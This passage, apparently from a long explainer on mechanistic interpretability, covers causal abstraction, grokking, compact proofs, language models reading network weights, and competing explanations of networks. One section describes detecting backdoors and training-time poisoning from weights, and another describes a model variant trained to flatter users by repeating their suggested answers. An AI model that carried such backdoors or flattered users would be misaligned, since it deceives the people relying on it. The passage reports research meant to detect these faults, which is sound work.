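The network matches the algorithm on inputs of 0s and 1s, but it accepts any numbers. Given 1, 0, 0.001, 0, both pairs disagree, so the algorithm's answer is 1. The network's output is about 0.008, which reads as 0. The choice of inputs also limits which interventions count. No combination of 0s and 1s sets h1 and h2 both to 2, but a researcher could set them to 2 by hand. The two units would then be equal, so by the translation the first pair "agrees". If the second pair also agrees, the algorithm's answer is 1, but the network's output is 0.04, which reads as 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid such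 cases by limiting this kind of abstraction to what happens in the model on its inputs. That is reasonable, but the result is then only about the network on those inputs, so it would be a mistake to quote it without stating them.

Identifying the algorithm required interpreting the output. W3 makes y either 0 or 0.01, but the example's designers chose the rule that 0 means "alike". Under the opposite rule, the same network would test for an odd number of 1s.

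Finally, the test needed a candidate algorithm, because it can only accept or reject algorithms that people propose. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out the usual order of work: propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, then use interchange interventions to test whether those parts have the effects that the algorithm requires. Here the algorithm came from psychology, before anybody looked at the weights. Somebody who had never heard of the task might still have worked out the algorithm from the weights, because the designers deliberately built many tidy differences into W1.

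All of this fits within "from weights alone" in the loose sense, except interpreting the output and possibly choosing the inputs, which depend on what the network is for. The argument did not involve the chip because the arithmetic was assumed to be exact.

### Networks that nobody designed

Training rarely produces anything as tidy as W1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also discuss a network trained on the shapes version of the task, and say that looking at its weights gives "no insight into whether or not it implements the algorithm". No group of its units corresponded directly to B1 or B2.

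But a trained network usually spreads a fact over many units, each of which also helps store others. A small example from the same paper uses two units to store two inputs, each 0 or 1, in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Inputs of 1 and 0 set the units to about 0.94 and −0.34, inputs of 0 and 1 set them to 0.34 and 0.94, and inputs of 1 and 1 set them to 1.28 and 0.60. Neither unit stores either input by itself, so to change the first input's stored value from 1 to 0 while leaving the second at 1, we have to change both units, from 1.28 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.94. If we tilt the coordinates back, we get two new variables that each hold exactly one input, and we can intervene on them separately.

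The researchers used an automatic search to find a rotation of the units in a layer under which the XNOR algorithm qualified as an abstraction of the trained network. They then intervened on the rotated variables by rotating the activations, changing one variable and rotating back.

Rotations are a simple kind of redescription. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system under some redescription, and they leave open how elaborate that redescription may be. If any redescription is allowed, the test becomes too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises this worry about causal abstraction in general.

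Trained networks also tend to match an algorithm only in part, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca. Suppose a network matches the XNOR algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. A second algorithm with this exception built in would match perfectly, so strictly speaking the network carries out the second algorithm. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the XNOR algorithm may still explain more. It is simpler, and it lets us say that the network has made a mistake about that pair, as we say of a calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2. We can't choose between the two descriptions from the percentage, because the choice depends on whether we want to reproduce the network's behaviour exactly or to say what it is doing when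 it works.

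## How much have researchers explained from weights so far?

The algorithm for comparing pairs came from psychology, and the network's designers chose weights to fit it. Researchers usually face the reverse problem of finding out whether weights already produced by training carry out any procedure that a person could follow. They first solved this problem convincingly for small networks with exact tasks.

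### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of architecture that language models use, to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time it got only those pairs right. Then, fairly suddenly, it started getting the others right too, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

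The network adds by rotating. On a clock face with 113 hours, each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a total above 113 simply comes round past the top. The input weights turn each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the hand goes round between 0 and 113. The middle of the network combines the two numbers using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

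cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 ),

which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.

A single value of k may barely separate the right answer from wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With k = 52, the same wrong answer scores −0.97, but other wrong answers come close to 1. The network added up the scores from five values of k, including 52, and only the right answer scored well on all five.

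The researchers saw part of this in the weights. When they rewrote the input weights as a sum of waves, only a few frequencies were large. They confirmed the rest by running the network, recording its activations and deleting parts of them. The answers were ruined when they deleted the five frequencies, but deleting everything else did little harm. This test is less strict than the matching condition for causal abstraction, but it also works by intervening on the network and comparing the results.

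### A proof that covers every input

Unlike testing a sample of inputs, a proof from a network's weights can guarantee something about untested inputs. The check of the XNOR network was a small example, in which four cases covered all sixteen inputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did the same for trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short sequence. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible sequences. Each network has one attention head, which collects information from the positions in a sequence in proportions it calculates from the input. The head gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output.

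A proof that uses this mechanism goes roughly as follows.

1. Put the sequences into groups, for example all those whose largest number is 40 and whose last number is 12.
2. Calculate from the weights the worst that could happen in each group: the least attention that 40 could receive, and the most that the other numbers could do to favour a wrong answer.
3. If 40 still gets the highest score, the network is right on every sequence in the group. If not, count the whole group as wrong.

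The proportion of sequences in the groups that pass is a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Its actual accuracy may be higher, because some groups fail the check even though the network gets their sequences right.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of writing such proofs. At one extreme, the proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the worst case always occurs in a sequence with at most three different numbers, which reduces the number of cases to closer to 64 cubed, or about 262,000. Still shorter proofs replace the weights with a simplified description, such as "attention rises with the size of the number", plus an allowance for what it leaves out. The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

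Because the proof doesn't describe the leftover parts of the weights, which look like noise, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer at once. These allowances add up from step to step, so a short proof guarantees much less than the network achieves. The method also requires an exact right answer for every input, which most conversations with a chatbot don't have.

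### Reading the printed numbers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could tell what small networks did from their weights alone, printed as text. It named the right game for each of four game-playing networks, with no list to choose from and no tools. Several researchers repeated the experiments within weeks and added controls.

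Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed the basic result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each named the game correctly 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The answers therefore depended on the weights, but mostly on those of the first layer. The networks' inputs were squares of a game board, so the first-layer weights form a map of where things appear, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap. When the group invented three new games and trained networks on them, Astra recovered the board's layout but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does.

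Networks that classify photographs are harder to read, because no single square of the input has a fixed meaning. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image networks with about 125,000 weights each. Claude could not run the networks or use a calculator, but its arithmetic was good. It worked out that one network had stopped after three training steps by using a stored running average that starts at 1 and keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step. The stored values were near 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9.

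Claude also found a real pattern in the output weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Seven units separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in the usual class order, from the other six, which are animals. Claude named the dataset correctly. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and changed nothing else. Claude found the split in its new place but kept the old class names, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

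The same thing happened with less famous images. Claude identified a network for Japanese characters as a classifier of handwritten digits, and one for fast food as a CIFAR-10 classifier. In a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, it correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees. These tests show that correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence that a language model has understood the weights. They don't show that a language model could never trace such a network, because most were single runs and nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand.

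*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows the same division between structure and meaning in other networks and over repeated attempts. Kundu trained four networks to play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, and its choices matched Kundu's calculations almost exactly. But to name a game, it had to remember what the bytes stand for, such as which one holds the ball's position in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no memory map that fitted them, and it never recognised the game.

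Kundu also found that a network's shape can suggest which task it was trained on. He trained networks on four control tasks and added dummy inputs and outputs so that all four would have the same shape. By mistake, he chose the shape that LunarLander, one of the four tasks, already has, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When he tried a different shape, Claude was right in all seven responses that mentioned dummy or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

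Two further tests suggest the limits of reading weights without tools. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), a language model had to find and silence the one input, out of 51, that had leaked the answer to a network during training. It did no better than a one-line calculation that looks for the input with the largest first-layer weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients to predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in each network, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered a relationship between two laboratory values in only one run of three. In the failed runs, it stopped doing the arithmetic and approximated the network as linear around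 one typical patient.

Liu and Yang also found evidence that Astra relies on more than surface patterns in the weights. They reordered the middle units of two networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changes the printed weights but not what the networks compute. Astra still reported the same relationships, with almost the same strengths.

### Calculating with the weights

A reader who can do calculations on the weights gets further, even without running the network. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three transformers that predict text one character at a time, about 7.1 million weights each. He removed the parts that show which character is which. Claude could multiply the weight matrices in Python but could not run any input through them. Its task was to find the copying heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current character and predict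 whatever followed it.

This is possible because one table of weights determines what a head looks for and another determines what it passes on. Multiplying the tables of an early head by those of a later one shows whether the first supplies what the second looks for. In all 15 runs, Claude included the head that Kundu had measured as the strongest copier. Kundu also asked which language each network was trained on, and Claude answered "English" every time, although one network had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

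The most complete explanations so far are of networks that were not trained. Astra can write the weights of a small network that plays Breakout, and Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to translate one of these networks back into an ordinary program. The models could inspect the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network doesn't respond to the bricks. It uses two units to register the ball's direction and four more to calculate where the ball will come down, and its second layer steers the paddle to that spot.

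Like the XNOR network, this network is easy to read because it was designed, in this case by a language model. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its units work as on/off switches. A network that learns Breakout by trial and error uses nearly all its weights, most of them small.

### Training a model to read weights

Language models can also learn to read weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) wanted to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Examining the weights is useful here because running a network won't reveal a backdoor unless the inputs happen to include the trigger.

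Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to imitate transformers with about 2,000. Each training step used a different transformer, so the model couldn't memorise them. At first it got stuck at 45% accuracy because it had learned a shortcut, ignoring half of the calculation, which gives 45.1%. When the researchers had it do only the multiplications by the weights, one at a time, and left the remaining steps to ordinary code, it reached 99% on new transformers. The model had access to all the weights throughout, but it couldn't chain the steps together.

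For the backdoor test, they trained the model to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" about some 4,400 transformers, many with deliberate but harmless defects and none with a backdoor. They then showed it 50 clean transformers and 50 with backdoors. Its score is the chance that it rates a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.93 on the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. On a faint kind of backdoor it scored 0.774, while a detector built on a few hand-picked statistics scored 0.445.

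Kabra and colleagues say their model detects statistical traces of backdoors but does not find the mechanism. At the setting that catches 94% of the simplest backdoors, it also wrongly flags a fifth of the clean networks. Goworek and colleagues found the same limit using Astra without special training. In all 10 runs, Astra identified a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. Detection like this can help an auditor decide which networks to investigate, but it doesn't yet explain how they work.

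### Running the network on text

The weights can matter less if a researcher may also run the network. Liu and Yang gave Astra a calculator that could run the patient networks, and Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Astra did as well when the calculator returned only the network's predictions as when it also held the weights. These networks had at most 20 inputs and smooth relationships between them, so a sensible set of trials covers most of what they do. A rare trigger would be harder to find through trials.

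Language models have too many possible inputs for this, so researchers combine the weights with samples of text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, tried to make the weights easier to understand by training a transformer on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which leaves few connections to follow. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether each remaining weight in such a network has a function that a person could describe.

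The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the network on text and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short test to identify those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". To score the test, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the test held. If removing a weight adds 10 units of error and putting it back in those places leaves 2, the test accounts for 0.8 of the effect. They also put the weight back only where the test did not hold, which should recover almost nothing if the test is good. If this recovers 0.1 of the effect, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as interpretable, and they disqualified any test that held in more than half of all places.

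They applied this to Gao's network, to two networks (one sparse, one dense) that Drori (2026) had trained on simple stories, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. In a dense network, few or no weights are zero. The table gives the proportion of nonzero weights that passed.

| Network | Passed on the text used to write the test | Passed reliably on ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
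| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The ranking of the networks is more trustworthy than the percentages, because using a different language model to write the tests changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but didn't change the ranking. In the dense networks, most of the apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used.

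One weight in Gao's network shows that how much researchers can explain depends on the descriptions they allow. The weight helps the network close quotation marks in code by holding back the closing mark while a string is unfinished. When the test could look only at the current piece of text, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A researcher using only such tests would have judged the weight meaningless. When the test could also look at the eight preceding pieces, the best score for the same weight rose to 0.83.

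Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a passing test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The result is also specific to the kind of text tested, which was a public collection of Python code used in place of the unpublished training data.

Single weights may simply be the wrong parts to look at in a dense network. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs using the weights 3 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. Every weight affects every answer. But the table is the sum of two simpler ones:

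| Original | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

The second component contributes nothing when the inputs are 1 and 1, and the first contributes nothing when they are 1 and −1. Each component has a clear function, although none of the original four weights does.

Parameter decomposition is a search for such components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) required that the components add up to the original weights, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each be simple. On toy networks whose correct parts they already knew, the search recovered those parts. The search doesn't rely on the weights alone, because it has to run the network on data to learn which components an input needs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also raise the concern that the components might reflect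 the requirements of the search more than the network's own computation. Success on toy networks doesn't resolve this concern for larger networks, whose correct parts nobody knows in advance.

### Watching activations

Many interpretability methods record a network's activations on particular inputs and look for patterns in them. Kundu's study includes a direct comparison of this approach with reading weights. He made three pairs of versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. In each pair, one version learned to answer questions correctly and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to identify which version repeated the user's answers and say where in the network the two versions differed.

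Claude chose correctly in all six attempts from the weights alone, and in all six when it could also see which words each head attended to on prompts it had written. Kundu then used 200 new questions to test whether the heads Claude had named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the flatterer than in the honest version. They did in all six attempts where Claude had seen attention patterns, and in none where it had seen only the weights.

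Kundu acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair. Claude had argued from the weights that certain heads copy answer labels to the output. A test of attention can't confirm or refute that, and Kundu did not remove those heads to see what happened. With only three pairs, the safest reading is that the weights were enough to tell the two versions apart, while activations gave a location that Kundu could confirm. Using activations also requires suitable inputs, and here Claude could write prompts to provoke flattery because it knew that was what it was looking for.

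### The argument that trained weights have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, doubt that explaining trained weights is the right goal. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its millions of weights hold what it has learned about the appearance of many objects, and there may be no short way to write that down. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that we understand such a network much better through its architecture, its objective (the measure of success in training), its learning rule and its data. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn and develop.

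Some results fit the view that training puts something into the weights that is hard to state as rules. In dense networks almost no single weight passed a reliable test, and the noise in the weights of even a tiny transformer spoiled the shortest proofs. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size and 82% for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit. This was one model's attempt in a single reply, so it doesn't prove that no short program exists.

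The adding network shows that a complete, short description of how a network was trained can leave out how it works. Its training recipe fits on a page, including the data, which are just sums. Nanda and colleagues knew the whole recipe from the beginning, but they still had to discover that the network adds by rotating. The recipe also doesn't determine the network's five frequencies, because a different random start leads to different ones.

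In practice, the recipe may also be missing or misleading. Liu and Yang trained one of their networks on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Anyone who knew only that the network had learned to predict recorded deaths would have no reason to suspect a problem with that group. Astra, with the calculator, found the group in all six runs. Hospitals often receive a model without its training data, and someone who plants a backdoor is unlikely to describe it in the documentation.

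How much the weights can be compressed also depends on how the network is trained. Gao's network learned from data under a rule that kept most of its weights at zero, and far more of the remaining weights had a job that researchers could describe. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary dense networks that have learned many separate facts. A network that can name the capital of every country has to store nearly 200 pairs of names, and no explanation will make that list much shorter, though one could still describe how the network looks up an entry.

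## Do the weights fix a single correct mechanism?

Researchers can study the same trained network and reach contradictory accounts of how it works. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and explained the same model differently. Both explanations seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms are inconsistent.

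One of the two teams may have made a mistake. Several incompatible explanations of one network may also pass the tests researchers use, in which case more careful work with the same tests would not settle the disagreement.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. Their first example has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to name the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the network combines, and say which units act as those gates.

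They began by looking for circuits, parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They deleted everything outside a circuit and counted the circuit as perfect if what was left still gave the right answer every time. Then, for each of its units, they looked for ways to divide the activations into a group that means 0 and a group that means 1, so that the unit behaves like a gate.

Taken alone, the first middle unit of the staircase network can be read as either an OR gate or an AND gate. It is 0 when both switches are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, it is an OR gate, and if we draw it between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate. The second middle unit is an AND gate either way. If we read both units as AND gates, both are 0 when no switch is on and also when one switch is on, but the network's output differs between these cases. The gates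 then no longer determine the output, so we have to read the first unit as an OR gate.

The trained network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carry it out. They tested two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and NOT, using interchange interventions to check whether groups of units matched each formula's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

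The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the middle layers from two units to five, the median went from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search. These figures are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

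These totals overstate how much there is to disagree about. Suppose a network contains two copies of the staircase network side by side and adds their outputs, and we read any positive result as 1. Each copy is a perfect circuit, and so are the two together. But these are not really three theories of the network, since testing each copy would show that both contribute and either one is enough. Similarly, a unit that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 gives the number of switches that are on, and OR and AND are both partial summaries of that count.

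Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would eliminate some of the competing explanations: an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify any omissions. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough. In their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a quite different account.

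### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the circuit search, Méloux and colleagues interpreted each unit's activation directly. Trained networks usually spread a fact over many units, so researchers transform the activations before interpreting them, for example by rotating them. The more freedom researchers have in choosing the transformation, the more algorithms they can match to the network.

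Section 3's rival algorithm for comparing two pairs is a simple example. Its D1 records whether the first pair agrees, and its D2 works out the final answer from all four inputs, whereas the two-step algorithm has one variable for each pair, B1 and B2. If we define a new variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 agree and 0 otherwise, it always equals B2, so renaming the variables turns the rival into the two-step algorithm. This translation looks odd only when we intervene. To set B1 to 1, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also replace D2's rule with one that compares only the last two inputs.

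Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If we may redescribe a network's activations in any way that loses no information, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must also have activations that would lead to each possible answer, and the network must have enough units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.

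The proof builds the redescription layer by layer. Here is the idea for B2 in a single layer:

1. Number the inputs. Read as binary numbers, the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 are 8 and the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 are 13.
2. Describe the layer by new coordinates, each of which holds the number of the current input. With two coordinates, input 8 gives (8, 8) and input 13 gives (13, 13). This is always possible because no two inputs produce the same activations.
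3. Let the first coordinate stand for B2. To read it, look up whether the last two inputs agree. They agree in input 8, so B2 is 1 there, and they disagree in input 13, so B2 is 0.
4. Copy the first coordinate from the run on 13 into the run on 8. The result is (13, 8), a pair that no input produces. To continue the run we have to turn this pair back into activations, and we are free to decide which. The algorithm's answer for this intervention is 1, so we pick unused activations that make the later layers output 1.
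5. Do the same for every other such pair.

Every intervention now gives the answer the algorithm predicts because we chose the translation to ensure this, even though the network may never have compared the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues see this as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument about walls and stones, since the redescribed network meets the causal requirements that were supposed to block the older argument.

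Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this happens in practice. They trained a separate network to find the redescription and varied its complexity. On the task of comparing two pairs, a small network under rotations matched the two-step algorithm well in its early layers but much less well in the third. With the complex redescriptions, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex redescription reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

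They then used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order in which the two names appear and uses it to pick the answer. Of the fully trained models, only the two larger ones could do the task. But complex redescriptions matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size when their weights were random. Those random models could not pick the right name, so the redescription must have supplied the ability.

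The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the redescription. One deliberately unhelpful algorithm, which stores the whole first object and then jumps to the answer, stayed at around 50% with every redescription the researchers used. They suspect that their redescribing network was too small.

Researchers who allow only rotations and similar linear maps may miss mechanisms that store information in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn little about the network from a successful match. Even linear maps can produce misleading matches, since in these experiments some matched the algorithm more accurately than the model itself performed the task.

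### Restricting the mappings by what they predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't think it refutes their account of what it means to carry out a computation. If a translation lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the translation. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little.

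As in the example of the child and the arrows, their reason is that people want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tried. People may also want to know what further training will change, and most tasks have no complete list of cases. For these purposes, an explanation has to name parts that the network itself uses on new inputs. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers should feed a price in Turkish lira into the same comparison. A translation built from a list of old inputs has no entry for lira.

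The Pythia experiment supports them, because the accuracy of a redescription trained on some names fell to a low level when the researchers tested it on others. Sutter and colleagues call their construction an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples at hand without capturing anything that carries over to others.

But ordinary tests on fresh examples would not have exposed the problem, since the same redescriptions did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names. So the restriction has to specify which new inputs count, and no general rule for this exists yet. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and between tasks. They see some reason to start with linear maps, since nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses, although researchers have found such storage in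 small recurrent networks. Linear maps are a reasonable default, but relying on them can also stop people from finding the exceptions.

### When another layer takes over

The cases so far involve competing explanations of one process, but a network can also have several processes that produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with about seven billion weights.

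The researchers gave the model prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, and a final step turns the total into scores for the possible next words. The first measure, the layer's direct effect, is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred word when put through the final step by itself. For the second, they ablated the layer, meaning they replaced its output, in this case with its output on other prompts. They then let the later layers respond and recorded how far the score fell.

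For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the score of the model's preferred word by less than the direct effect. We would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, because it also removes information that later layers might use. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18 in one example, the attention part of layer 20 added far more to the score than it had before. Some later layers that normally lower the score also lowered it less. Together, these changes typically offset about 70% of the loss.

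Nobody had trained the model to do this. Chinchilla 7B's training used no form of dropout, a technique that encourages a network to develop backups by switching off random parts of it during training.

Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 3 because other layers compensate. A researcher who relies on ablation alone will credit the layer with less than a third of its contribution, and would conclude that it does nothing if the compensation were complete. Finding no change after removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the part is unused. This may affect some of the results in the last section, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed weights one at a time. If other weights compensate in dense networks, the effect of each removal understates what that weight normally does. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so it is unclear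 how much this matters for single weights.

Measuring a layer's direct effect as well helps, but it leaves out the layer's effects through later layers. Researchers could also ablate several parts together, which McGrath and colleagues say would be needed to find out whether layer 20 only restores the score or also rebuilds the information that layer 18 would have passed on.

Later work suggests that the effect also occurs in models other than Chinchilla, but unreliably. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair after the removal of single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, across the full range of their training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Interventions can also mislead in the opposite way. Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a group of activations may activate a pathway that is inactive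 in normal use, so that the researcher credits the group with a job it doesn't do. Wu and colleagues replied that such an intervention still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

The same weights determine the usual route, the backup, and when each one operates, so self-repair does not show that the weights leave the mechanism undecided. An algorithm that includes only the usual route will fail some intervention tests, and adding a variable for the backup can correct it.

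### Which disagreements matter

Some rival explanations are harmless. Physicists can describe a pendulum using Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation of mechanics, which refer to different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite these formulations as a precedent for accepting more than one explanation. Two coordinate systems for the same activations are similarly harmless if researchers can translate every intervention in either one into the other.

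The redescriptions that failed on new names are different. Anyone who took one of them as an account of how Pythia handles sentences about Juana and Kristi would wrongly expect it to work for other people too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria that count against such explanations. An explanation should succeed on data that were not available when it was devised, and it should be hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make it fit worse or make it more complicated. The construction in the proof does badly on the second criterion, because the same recipe would have matched a different algorithm equally well.

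The XOR networks fall in between. All of their perfect circuits give the same answers on the inputs that matter, so we can tell them apart by changing the weights but not by testing new inputs. In the network with two copies of the staircase light, someone who believes that only the left copy produces the output would wrongly expect the network to fail if further training damaged that copy. The mistake matters only if somebody alters the network.

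The obvious next step with the two contradictory explanations of one model is to find a new input or intervention for which they predict different results, and test it. Compact proofs like those of Gross and colleagues offer another way to compare explanations, since a more faithful account of the mechanism tends to give a tighter guarantee. This is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs a promising method.

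The weights fix what the network computes, but not which shorter description of it we should give. A language model keeps receiving new inputs, so a description that fits only the cases used to find it is a poor guide to how the model will behave on new ones, even if it passes every intervention test on the original cases.

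## Can hardware change what the same weights do?

With exact arithmetic, the same weights would always turn the same input into the same scores. But computers round after nearly every step, and the rounding varies between number formats, programs and chips. Users usually wouldn't notice the difference, but sometimes it changes the answer.

### Rounding the four-input network

The network that computes whether two pairs are alike is easy to break this way, because its output on inputs of 0s and 1s is always either 0 or 0.01. Geiger and colleagues did not test it with rounded weights, but we can work out the effect of rounding from the 36 weights they chose.

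Engineers usually store each of a trained model's weights in 16 bits, and they often round the weights to fit in 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Four bits can represent 16 different values. A common scheme, symmetric quantization, uses 15 of them. It takes the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and multiplies them by a scale that turns 7 into the size of the largest weight. The largest weight here is 1, so the available weights are multiples of 1/7. The 1s, −1s and 0s stay the same, but −0.99 rounds to −1, because the next closest available weight is −6/7, or about −0.86.

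With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127 and the steps are 1/127. Then −0.99 rounds to −126/127, or about −0.992.

| First pair | Second pair | Output, original weights | Output, 8-bit | Output, 4-bit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| agrees | disagrees | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0 | not alike |
| disagrees | agrees | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0 | not alike |
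| disagrees | disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |

An output of 0 means "alike", so the 4-bit network classifies every input as "alike" and gets 8 of the 16 wrong. The 8-bit network still gets all 16 right. Any format with more than 50 steps between 0 and 1 is precise enough, because −0.99 then rounds to something other than −1.

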